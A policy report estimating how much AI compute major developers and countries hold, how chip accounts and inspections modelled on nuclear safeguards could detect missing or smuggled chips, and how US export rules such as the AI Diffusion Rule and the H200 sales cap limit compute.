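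Spending suggests a lower total. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, although the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Taking 42% of OpenAI's 1.64 million would give Anthropic under 700,000. However, two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic probably provided 500,000 to 700,000 on their own, and Anthropic also rented many chips from Google and elsewhere. The bill may have been lower because Anthropic paid less per unit of compute or because most of its growth came late in the year. The spending and power figures conflict, but the campuses make a total above a million believable.

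The 2024 estimate is based on spending alone because there is no power figure for that year. Anthropic was probably spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year by December. At $1.95 an hour, an H100-equivalent costs about $17,100 a year, so that spending would pay for about 209,000 of them.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The fourth column gives the top of each interval divided by the bottom, so a smaller number means a more precise estimate.

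| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.8 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.0 | A rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
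| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 1.3 | Company statements about two sites |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over DeepMind, but the intervals are far too wide to be sure. The dataset doesn't include any Chinese developers yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' greater familiarity with American companies, and says the omission doesn't necessarily reflect their priorities.

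### What the public record misses

Epoch AI can't fully break down who owns about a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips. Many of the owners are smaller cloud companies, of which there are dozens. Epoch AI calculates this "Other" category by subtracting the known owners from the total, so mistakes in the other figures affect it too. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly. The error had inflated "Other" and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the compute in its "China" category.

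Sales through intermediaries make it harder to tell who ends up with the chips. Nvidia often books a sale when a server builder in Taiwan takes delivery, long before the final owner receives the hardware. It estimates who the final customers are from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and on that basis attributes 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. It publishes that percentage without naming the end customers.

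Little is publicly known about state and military holdings, except for machines that governments advertise, such as El Capitan, an American supercomputer with about 44,500 AMD chips. If a defence ministry bought its own servers, they would probably be counted under "Other", and if it rented servers, they would be counted in a cloud company's total. Government purchases still enter the world total, because AMD or Nvidia reports the revenue, but chips that a state designed, made and used without selling them would be missing from it.

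Epoch AI's total leaves out gaming chips and some brands of AI chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs. Epoch AI thinks the missing brands probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the total still includes retired chips, though sales have grown so fast that old chips matter little.

The delay between sale and operation makes a larger difference. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Overheating racks delayed many GB200 servers for months after delivery. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The five developers in the table had about 6.1 million between them, which is 38% of the higher figure and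 51% of the lower one. Whether they used most of the world's working AI compute therefore depends on how long installation typically took.

### Which disclosures would help most

Legal disclosure requirements can make compute estimates much more precise, as in the case of CoreWeave. Before selling shares to the public, the company had to file a prospectus with the US securities regulator. The prospectus listed its chip count and power capacity at the end of each year, including 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents of operating compute at the end of 2025, with an interval of 758,000 to 805,000. The top of that interval is 6% above the bottom, compared with 75% for OpenAI.

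Estimates of world and company totals would improve most if chip designers had to report sales every quarter by model and final customer. Counts by model would remove the guesses about prices that cause much of the error, and customer names would split up the "Other" category. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon already discloses part of this. It reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025 in its annual report, and Epoch AI estimates from this that about 110,000 were its main AI chip. Nvidia, which has a vastly larger share of the market, publishes no regular count. It would presumably object that customers' names are commercially sensitive. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would meet most of that objection, but outsiders would learn less.

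Sales reports would barely narrow the two widest intervals in the table. Even if Google's exact number of running chips were known, DeepMind's share could still be anywhere from 32% to 67%, so the top of its interval would be about 2.1 times the bottom instead of 2.5. Publishing the share alone would reduce that ratio to about 1.7. Google and Meta could each report the percentage of their compute that their AI laboratories use every year without revealing any individual project. OpenAI could remove most of the lower tail of the estimate for its compute by saying what its gigawatt figures include.

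The range for smuggled chips is wider than any of these, with a high end more than five times the low end. Requiring sellers to name their final customers would do little to narrow it, because smugglers hide behind front companies.

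## Checking the accounts and searching for missing chips

Even if a smuggler puts a false name on an invoice, a diverted chip leaves a gap in somebody's records. Nuclear inspectors look for such gaps by comparing the amount of material recorded in a country's accounts with the amount they find. The same comparison works for AI chips, but it can't reveal chips that never entered the accounts, so inspectors would also have to search for undeclared sites.

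### Balancing the accounts

To work out what a country should hold, inspectors take its stock at the last count, add the chips it received, and subtract the chips it shipped out or retired. Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 H100s, receives 400,000, ships 150,000 abroad and retires 50,000:

1,000,000 + 400,000 − 150,000 − 50,000 = 1,200,000

If inspectors count only 1,170,000 chips, 30,000 are unaccounted for, or 2.5% of the expected stock. Running in one cluster at 40% of their rated speed, those missing chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

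The gap may still have an innocent explanation, and the first one to check is timing. At 400,000 chips a year, about 33,000 arrive each month. If the accounts record a chip when the seller ships it, and inspectors count only installed chips, a one-month delay would explain the whole gap. Chips also sit in warehouses. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. The accounts would need separate lines for chips in transit and in storage, and inspectors would have to count those chips too.

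Measurement error is a smaller problem for chips than for nuclear material, which may be powder, pellets or scrap that inspectors have to weigh and sample. Inspectors can count chips individually, so most errors would be clerical, such as an operator replacing a failed chip without reporting it. Suppose these errors make the annual count uncertain by 12,000 chips, or 1% of the stock. They could then explain a gap of 10,000 chips in the accounts, but a gap of 30,000 would be well outside the margin of error.

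Inspectors can catch a small, steady loss by adding up the gaps over several years. Random errors partly cancel, so over five years the margin of error grows only to about 27,000 chips (12,000 × √5). A real loss of 10,000 chips a year would add up to 50,000 in that time.

The closest thing to a real balance of this kind concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, is too large to be a clerical error. Storage or late installation could explain part of it, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

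### The first declaration

Every later balance depends on the opening figure. If a country has 1,050,000 chips and declares 1,000,000, the hidden 50,000 never enter the accounts, and the books can still balance every year. Curtis and Wyckoff raise this problem in a commentary on a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. Shavit's system would track chips from the factory and check random samples, but it might miss chips that were on the market before it started.

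Inspectors could check a country's first declaration against past production and sales. This would give a good estimate for some countries but not for China, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the chips smuggled there by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies also obtained roughly 1.1 million legally or from domestic makers, so an honest Chinese declaration could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.7 million. Inspectors relying on sales records alone would find it hard to catch a government that left out half a million.

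A detailed declaration is easier to disprove than a single national total. Baker points out that if a state lists what it holds at each site, a visit to one site can expose a false report. Detail also gives a state more chances to contradict itself. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. In North Korea, the agency found in its first inspections that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

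### Checking a random sample

Nobody needs to examine all 1.2 million chips to find out whether some are missing. Inspectors can draw identifiers at random from the registry and ask the operators to produce those chips. If a share f of the listed chips is missing and inspectors make n checks, the probability that they find at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, each random check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a chip that is present, and the chance that all n checks do is (1 − f)^n. With 1% missing, the chance that 300 checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

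| Share missing | Chips missing from 1.2 million | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60,000 | 45 | 59 |
| 2.5% | 30,000 | 91 | 119 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips. The same 300 checks would find a 1% shortfall among 100,000 chips or 10 million.

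A sample is good at detecting a shortfall but gives only a rough estimate of its size. If three chips in a sample of 300 are missing, the best estimate is that 1% of the stock is missing, but the true share could easily be from 0.2% to 2.9%. In a stock of 1.2 million, that is between about 2,500 and 35,000 chips. Inspectors would need a much larger sample, or a full count, to narrow that range.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise dummy chips. If they spot one only half the time, they need about 600 checks instead of 300. They must also stop operators from explaining missing chips by claiming they were recently moved elsewhere. Baker suggests requiring data centres to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, as the IAEA requires for some nuclear material.

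Inspectors who sample chips from a list can only discover that listed chips are missing. To find unlisted chips at a declared site, they would have to count the chips in the server rooms, check rooms that supposedly contain none, and watch the exits while they do so.

The IAEA combines rough and precise checks. Its inspectors measure many containers quickly, which would reveal a large removal from a few of them. They then measure a random sample carefully, which would reveal small removals from many. The agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. In a data centre, the quick check could be a count of racks and a power reading, and the careful one could be a signed reply from each sampled chip.

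The agency also visits often enough to find a diversion before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. Depending on the material, that means every one, three or twelve months. By the same rule, an annual chip count would be too slow if someone could use the missing chips to finish a forbidden training run in three months.

Such checks look affordable, though getting permission to enter the buildings would be harder than paying for the visits. Baker considered an extreme case in which the world has 2.5 billion AI chips and a violator needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. A 90% chance of detection would then take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. With 20 million chips and 10,000 missing, the same chance would take about 4,600 checks. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories, besides checking 25,000 seals. Its verification budget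 in 2022 was around $150 million, less than the price of 4,000 AI chips at $40,000 each.

### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Baker compared three groups of nuclear agreements: treaties against the spread of weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. Accounts and inspections matter most in the first group, where the IAEA checks states' declarations of their nuclear material.

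The IAEA's record at declared sites is very good. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's standard safeguards. States that wanted weapons built secret facilities instead. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did so while under those safeguards, and the inspections failed to reveal them. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and it was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

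Governments designed the early safeguards to cover only declared sites. Some negotiators thought intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plants, and many states would not have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA offered states stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location. No state under one is known to have completed a secret weapons programme, but few have tried, so this is weak evidence that the protocols work. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both the original safeguards and a protocol.

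The IAEA has rarely discovered a secret site by itself. Baker looked at the four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

Baker then sketches how a similar system could verify chip accounts. Inspectors or instruments would monitor output at chip factories and check what leaves through the gates. Cameras would follow shipments, and random checks at data centres would reveal missing chips. Inspectors would also watch the destruction of old chips so that nobody could keep working ones and report them as destroyed. Satellites, purchase records and visits to suspicious locations would help find chips at undeclared sites.

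Baker counts at least five layers of defence against the use of many chips at undeclared locations. Baker thinks that combining factory monitoring, random checks at data centres and a waiting period before old chips are destroyed could detect each attempted violation at least 90% of the time. The sketch shows that methods with a good record in nuclear verification could be adapted for chips, but not that governments would accept all of them at once. Several layers would fail together if a government refused to let inspectors in. The Iraqi case is a reason to include a right to search undeclared locations in the first agreement rather than add it later, because each state had to accept the Additional Protocols separately and many never did.

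### Finding hidden data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller amounts of compute become dangerous. They find that existing proposals concentrate on keeping declared chips within the rules. Two of the eight they review include no method of finding hidden chips.

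Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's ownership data, which they say traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

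The units are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not chips, since Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. This matters to anyone searching for a building, because a million H100-equivalents could be only about 400,000 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers.

"Traced" is also too strong a word for most of the 15.7 million. Epoch AI estimated how many Nvidia chips went to each hyperscaler mainly from how much of Nvidia's revenue came from each. It did not follow any chip to a site, and it assumes that none of the chips credited to the largest customers went elsewhere. Its April 2026 correction to the total was as large as the supposed limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

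Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the total, and that share has since risen to about 46%. Both figures depend on how much work researchers have done on large, visible sites, so neither measures how much compute is hidden.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller.

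| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: only 3% of small and mid-size US commercial buildings have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

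Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. This limit comes from a single test of an image classifier by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also a very small sample, and one of them was a small university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

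The limit is also likely to stay the same in megawatts while the compute that fits within it grows. Using the server figures given earlier, 10 megawatts of computing equipment would run about 6,900 H100s, or enough GB200 chips to equal about 12,100 H100s.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top end would be difficult to hide. The 30,000 missing chips in the earlier example would fall well within that range.

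### How many chips smugglers have moved

The smuggling of AI chips into China is the best test of these methods so far. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI calculates the figure in two ways. The first starts with 12 alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that compute comes from two cases, the Super Micro servers in the American indictment (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the chips missing from Megaspeed (111,000). Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations, and some of the chips may not have reached China.

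Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling has been detected. It uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. The 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 at 80% and 2.8 million at 10%, before any discount for false allegations or chips that never arrived. With those discounts, this method gives a median of 530,000.

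The other method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024, by its estimate) by the number of chips each sells a year (which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is 700,000.

Other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its black-market model from CNAS. All three could share the same mistake about how much a typical seller sells.

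The known cases became public through indictments and journalism. American officials had put a hold on shipments to the Super Micro defendants' front company long before the indictment. Reporters found other cases by talking to sellers, who have to advertise to find customers and who break no Chinese law by selling the chips. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a claimed stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

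Inspection by the seller has a mixed record. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site visit to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled. A single visit can't rule out smuggling, because the chips can be moved afterward.

### What each method can find

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Who has to cooperate |
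|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites with unusual cooling | Small or disguised sites; who uses the chips | Nobody |
| Power data | Large, constant loads | Sites with their own generators; what the power is for | Electricity companies |
| Customs and purchase records | Routes, front companies and mismatched shipments | Mislabelled goods; chips made and used in one country | Customs offices, or data sellers |
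| National intelligence | Secret sites and purchasing networks | Whatever the agencies don't look for or won't share | The agencies |
| Whistleblowers | Sites of any size, and their purpose | Projects with few or frightened staff | People inside |

Power data can narrow the search for data centres but seldom confirm that a site is one. A 10-megawatt load that hardly changes between day and night could be a data centre, but it could also be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably too low, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Checking power data against satellite images helps because the two methods have different weaknesses. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse from above may use far more electricity than a warehouse would.

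Public evidence on AI compute is most limited for China, where an international agreement would need it most. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat open data on China's AI clusters as a lower bound and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

Customs records cover more countries, but they can badly misstate where chips end up. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States would have to import about 15% of the world's chip production to match what it uses, but it reports only 3% of world chip imports because many chips enter the country inside other products.

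Comparing two countries' records of the same trade is more revealing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have much more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of servers as in the Super Micro case, it bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. But the records could also differ because importers often report where goods were made, while exporters report where they are sending them.

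Searching the records for individual shipments finds much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. In Chinese government records, it also found 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its total leaves out shipments with vague descriptions. Its results are more useful for identifying routes and buyers than for estimating quantities.

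Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can find what the other methods miss, but nobody can plan when they will. A large hidden data centre is harder to keep secret than a small one because building it takes more electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review include protection for whistleblowers. This protection would be hardest to guarantee in the countries where informers face the greatest risks.

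A tip from an intelligence agency also needs checking, because other governments may suspect that the agency is mistaken or has its own motives. The IAEA can often check a tip about nuclear material even after the material has gone. At three suspected sites in Iran, its inspectors took samples and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. AI chips leave no such residue, so inspectors who arrived after a site had been emptied might find racks, cables and excess cooling equipment, but nothing to establish how many chips had been there. The 24 hours' notice that the IAEA usually gives may therefore be too long for chip inspections.

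## Limits on total compute in United States export rules

The United States has tried to limit how much AI compute countries can acquire. The most detailed attempt is BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced a week before it left office in January 2025. It set quotas for most countries and limited the share of their chips that large cloud companies could put in different places. BIS never enforced it. Later rules cap some sales to China and restrict rented compute, but none counts all the compute a country or company has.

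### Three groups of countries

The rule divided buyers into three groups based on where they were located and where their ultimate parent company was headquartered. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the groups.

| Group | Members | How BIS would treat chip purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No quota, and usually no licence if the buyer certified that it would follow certain conditions |
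| Middle | Every country not in the other two groups, including India, Israel, Poland and Malaysia | A quota for each country |
| Bottom | Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumed refusal |

A company's headquarters could override its location. A Chinese company's German subsidiary would probably have been refused, although Germany was in the top group.

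Each middle-group country could import 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until the country had used up its quota, and refuse them afterwards. A government could double the quota to 1.58 billion TPP by giving the United States certain assurances.

Suppose two Malaysian companies had obtained licences for 20,000 and 25,000 H100s. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 712 million, which would have left 78 million under the cap, enough for 4,900 more H100s. A third company that wanted 10,000 could have obtained fewer than half of them. If Malaysia's government had then given the assurances, the remaining allowance would have grown to nearly 55,000 H100s.

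The order of applications therefore mattered a great deal. A hospital network that applied in the autumn could lose out to a speculative data centre that had applied that spring. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to the Allied powers' rationing in the First World War and warns companies that they are racing other importers in their own country for the quota.

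### What the quota left out

Small orders did not need a licence. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent was based in a country in the bottom group. The seller had to ship directly to the final recipient, not through a distributor, and send BIS the recipient's statement that it was within the limit. Thirty buyers importing the maximum would have exceeded the whole national quota in one year.

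Chips that companies imported to develop, produce or store other advanced chips did not count either. Companies using this exemption had to keep records of the chips that entered and left each facility, and update those records at least every six months.

The largest exclusion was for approved companies. Companies based in the top group could apply for universal approval, which let them build in any top- or middle-group country. Other companies, except those from the bottom group, could apply for national approval, which gave them their own allocation in one country. BIS would check applicants' security and their links to embargoed countries' governments and armed forces. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, national approval could give a single company access to over 300,000 H100s, more than six times its country's entire quota.

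The table adds up what Malaysia could have received through all these routes in an invented but plausible case.

| Route | Limit | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the country | 50,000 |
| Three American cloud companies with universal approval, each owning 1 million H100s | 7% of each company's total | 210,000 |
| One Malaysian company with national approval | Its own allocation | 300,000 |
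| Twenty small buyers, in one year | 26.9 million TPP each | 34,000 |
| Total | None | 594,000 |

Malaysia would have ended up with almost twelve times its quota without breaking any rule. The quota gave companies a reason to seek approval, and so to accept American security standards, more than it limited compute in the country.

### Where a cloud company could put its chips

Companies with universal approval could buy as many chips as they liked, but the rule limited where they could install them. A company could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power in middle-group countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

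An American cloud company with 1 million H100s could therefore have had up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have been in the middle group, but placing all 250,000 there would have required at least four countries, because the company could put at most 70,000 in each. The other 250,000 could have gone to partners such as Japan or Germany.

These limits rise as the company's total grows. Suppose the company has 1 million chips, including 70,000 in Malaysia, and wants to add 10,000 there. For 80,000 to be 7% of its total, the total must reach about 1,143,000, so the company must also install 133,000 chips elsewhere. The rule would have slowed expansion in Malaysia only if the company was expanding more slowly elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its 7% limit would have been about 350,000, seven times the national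 quota.

The percentages applied to all the AI compute owned by a company, its subsidiaries and its parents. To enforce them, BIS would have needed to know each company's worldwide total, which would have been new. Five American hyperscalers own roughly 71% of the world's AI compute, so if all five had obtained universal approval, BIS would have needed an account of most of the world's stock. But because only owned compute counted towards a company's total, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, would have been recorded as having almost none.

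### The dashboard

BIS set up a public web page to show each country's quota and how much BIS had licensed against it so far. Exporters, importers and foreign governments could all have checked the same running total, which no other compute rule has offered.

The total would have had large gaps even if everything had gone to plan. BIS counted exports from January 1, 2025, so it left out chips already in a country. If a country with 40,000 H100s and a country with none had each imported another 50,000, the dashboard would have shown 50,000 for both, although the first had 90,000. Small orders and approved companies' chips would also have been missing. In the case above, the dashboard would have shown 50,000 for Malaysia instead of 594,000.

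BIS last updated the dashboard on January 15, 2025, two days after it announced the rule.

### Objections to country quotas

Industry and several American partners protested. One obvious problem was that India and Malta had the same quota despite their very different sizes. The rule also split the European Union, placing Germany in the top group and Poland in the middle one, although they share a single market.

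The quota was also small compared with what some countries were already building. In the ChinaTalk discussion of the rule, Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Running 50,000 H100s takes about 73 megawatts, or about a fortieth of what Malaysia was adding. Not all of those data centres were for AI, but Malaysia would still have depended on approved companies for most of its growth.

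A fixed limit also becomes stricter every year as the world's compute grows. Fifty thousand H100s were about 0.25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and will be about 0.1% at the end of 2026, if Epoch AI's growth estimates hold. BIS described the framework as a three-year roadmap that would give companies predictability, but it did not set quotas for later years because it said security needs and the industry were still changing. Predictability and flexibility are both reasonable aims, but a company planning a data centre for 2029 probably could not have relied on the roadmap.

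Supporters of the rule could reply that the quota was not meant to meet a country's full demand, since small buyers did not need it and large ones could apply for approval. The rule discouraged very large clusters under operators that the US government had not examined. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, asked in the same ChinaTalk discussion whether it was in America's interest to build huge state-backed AI facilities "out in the middle of the plains of Kazakhstan".

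Foreign governments might also have bought from other suppliers. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) expects data centres to be built where power is cheap, obstacles are few and incentives are generous. He notes that these places are not always reliably aligned with the United States or easy to insulate from Beijing. This is a good reason to watch what gets built there, but governments that are not firmly aligned with the United States are also the most likely to turn to Chinese suppliers when refused American chips.

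Chinese chip suppliers had little to offer in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output that year equalled about 530,000 H100s, and Chinese buyers were still paying smugglers for American chips, which suggests that Huawei could not meet demand at home. The threat of buying from China was fairly weak when the rule came out. It will grow stronger as China produces more chips, and a quota that lasts many years has to allow for that.

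### Eighteen months on the books

Most companies had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The quotas stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months but had no effect.

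The pause caused some confusion about older restrictions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 stating that the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries remained in force.

BIS formally rescinded the quotas on November 19, 2026, saying that the rule "has never been enforced". There is therefore no evidence on whether the quotas would have worked, how many companies would have sought approval, or how accurate their reports would have been.

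Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the authorisation for Data Center Validated End Users among the provisions that BIS deleted in the rescission. The deletion ended those sites' duty to keep inventory logs, which was the part of the American rules that came closest to counting installed chips.

### Half of American sales

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule on January 15, 2026. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

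The rule limits totals for each chip model rather than setting a single quota for a country. The TPP of a model exported to China and Macau may be no more than half of the TPP of that model shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Both amounts are counted from the model's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application.

For example, if American customers had received 1 million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. Those 500,000 chips would have a combined TPP of 7.9 billion, ten times the quota that the Diffusion Rule gave India. The rule gave China no quota because it placed China in the bottom group.

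Because the cap is a ratio, it rises whenever American customers buy more, but it does not fall when they stop buying. If they all switched to a newer chip next year, the million H200s they had already received would still allow 500,000 exports. Each eligible model also has its own cap, so exports of AMD's MI325X would not count against the H200's cap. Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers, but the rule sets no ceiling on China's total compute.

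The exporter must tell BIS how many units of the chip model have shipped in the United States and supply evidence that exports will stay under the 50% cap. This should be easy for Nvidia, but a server builder that applies to export H200s knows only its own sales and would need Nvidia's figures. If several companies apply at once, only BIS can see whether their combined orders exceed the cap.

An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The tests cover speed, memory and connections, so they can confirm that the chips are what the exporter says they are, but not how many are being shipped or where they go next. Most of the chips are made abroad and must therefore enter the United States first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that they would presumably face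 a 25% tariff on entry. This route makes it easier to keep count of the chips, because every legal shipment passes through American customs twice.

After delivery, BIS has to rely on what the buyer tells it. The exporter must submit a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, but gets the names from the Chinese data centre or another party to the sale. The cap also doesn't count Huawei's chips, smuggled chips or any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The US government can count what it licensed but has to estimate these other sources, most of which Beijing could find out about.

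### More than 12 million TPP of rented compute

The Trump administration also drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule with its own tiers, but withdrew it in March 2026. No one ever had to count compute under the draft, and the countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle group remained without quotas.

The eventual replacement dealt with Chinese companies that rent compute abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from China and other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count together. Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers exceed the threshold.

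Under the rule, the data centre operator has to find out who owns or controls its customers, since it knows how much compute each one rents. A company selling chips to the operator must obtain the results of these checks and be able to show them to BIS. If the operator can't or won't answer the seller's questions, the seller is presumed to know about the restricted use unless it can resolve the doubt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), even if a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use might need one.

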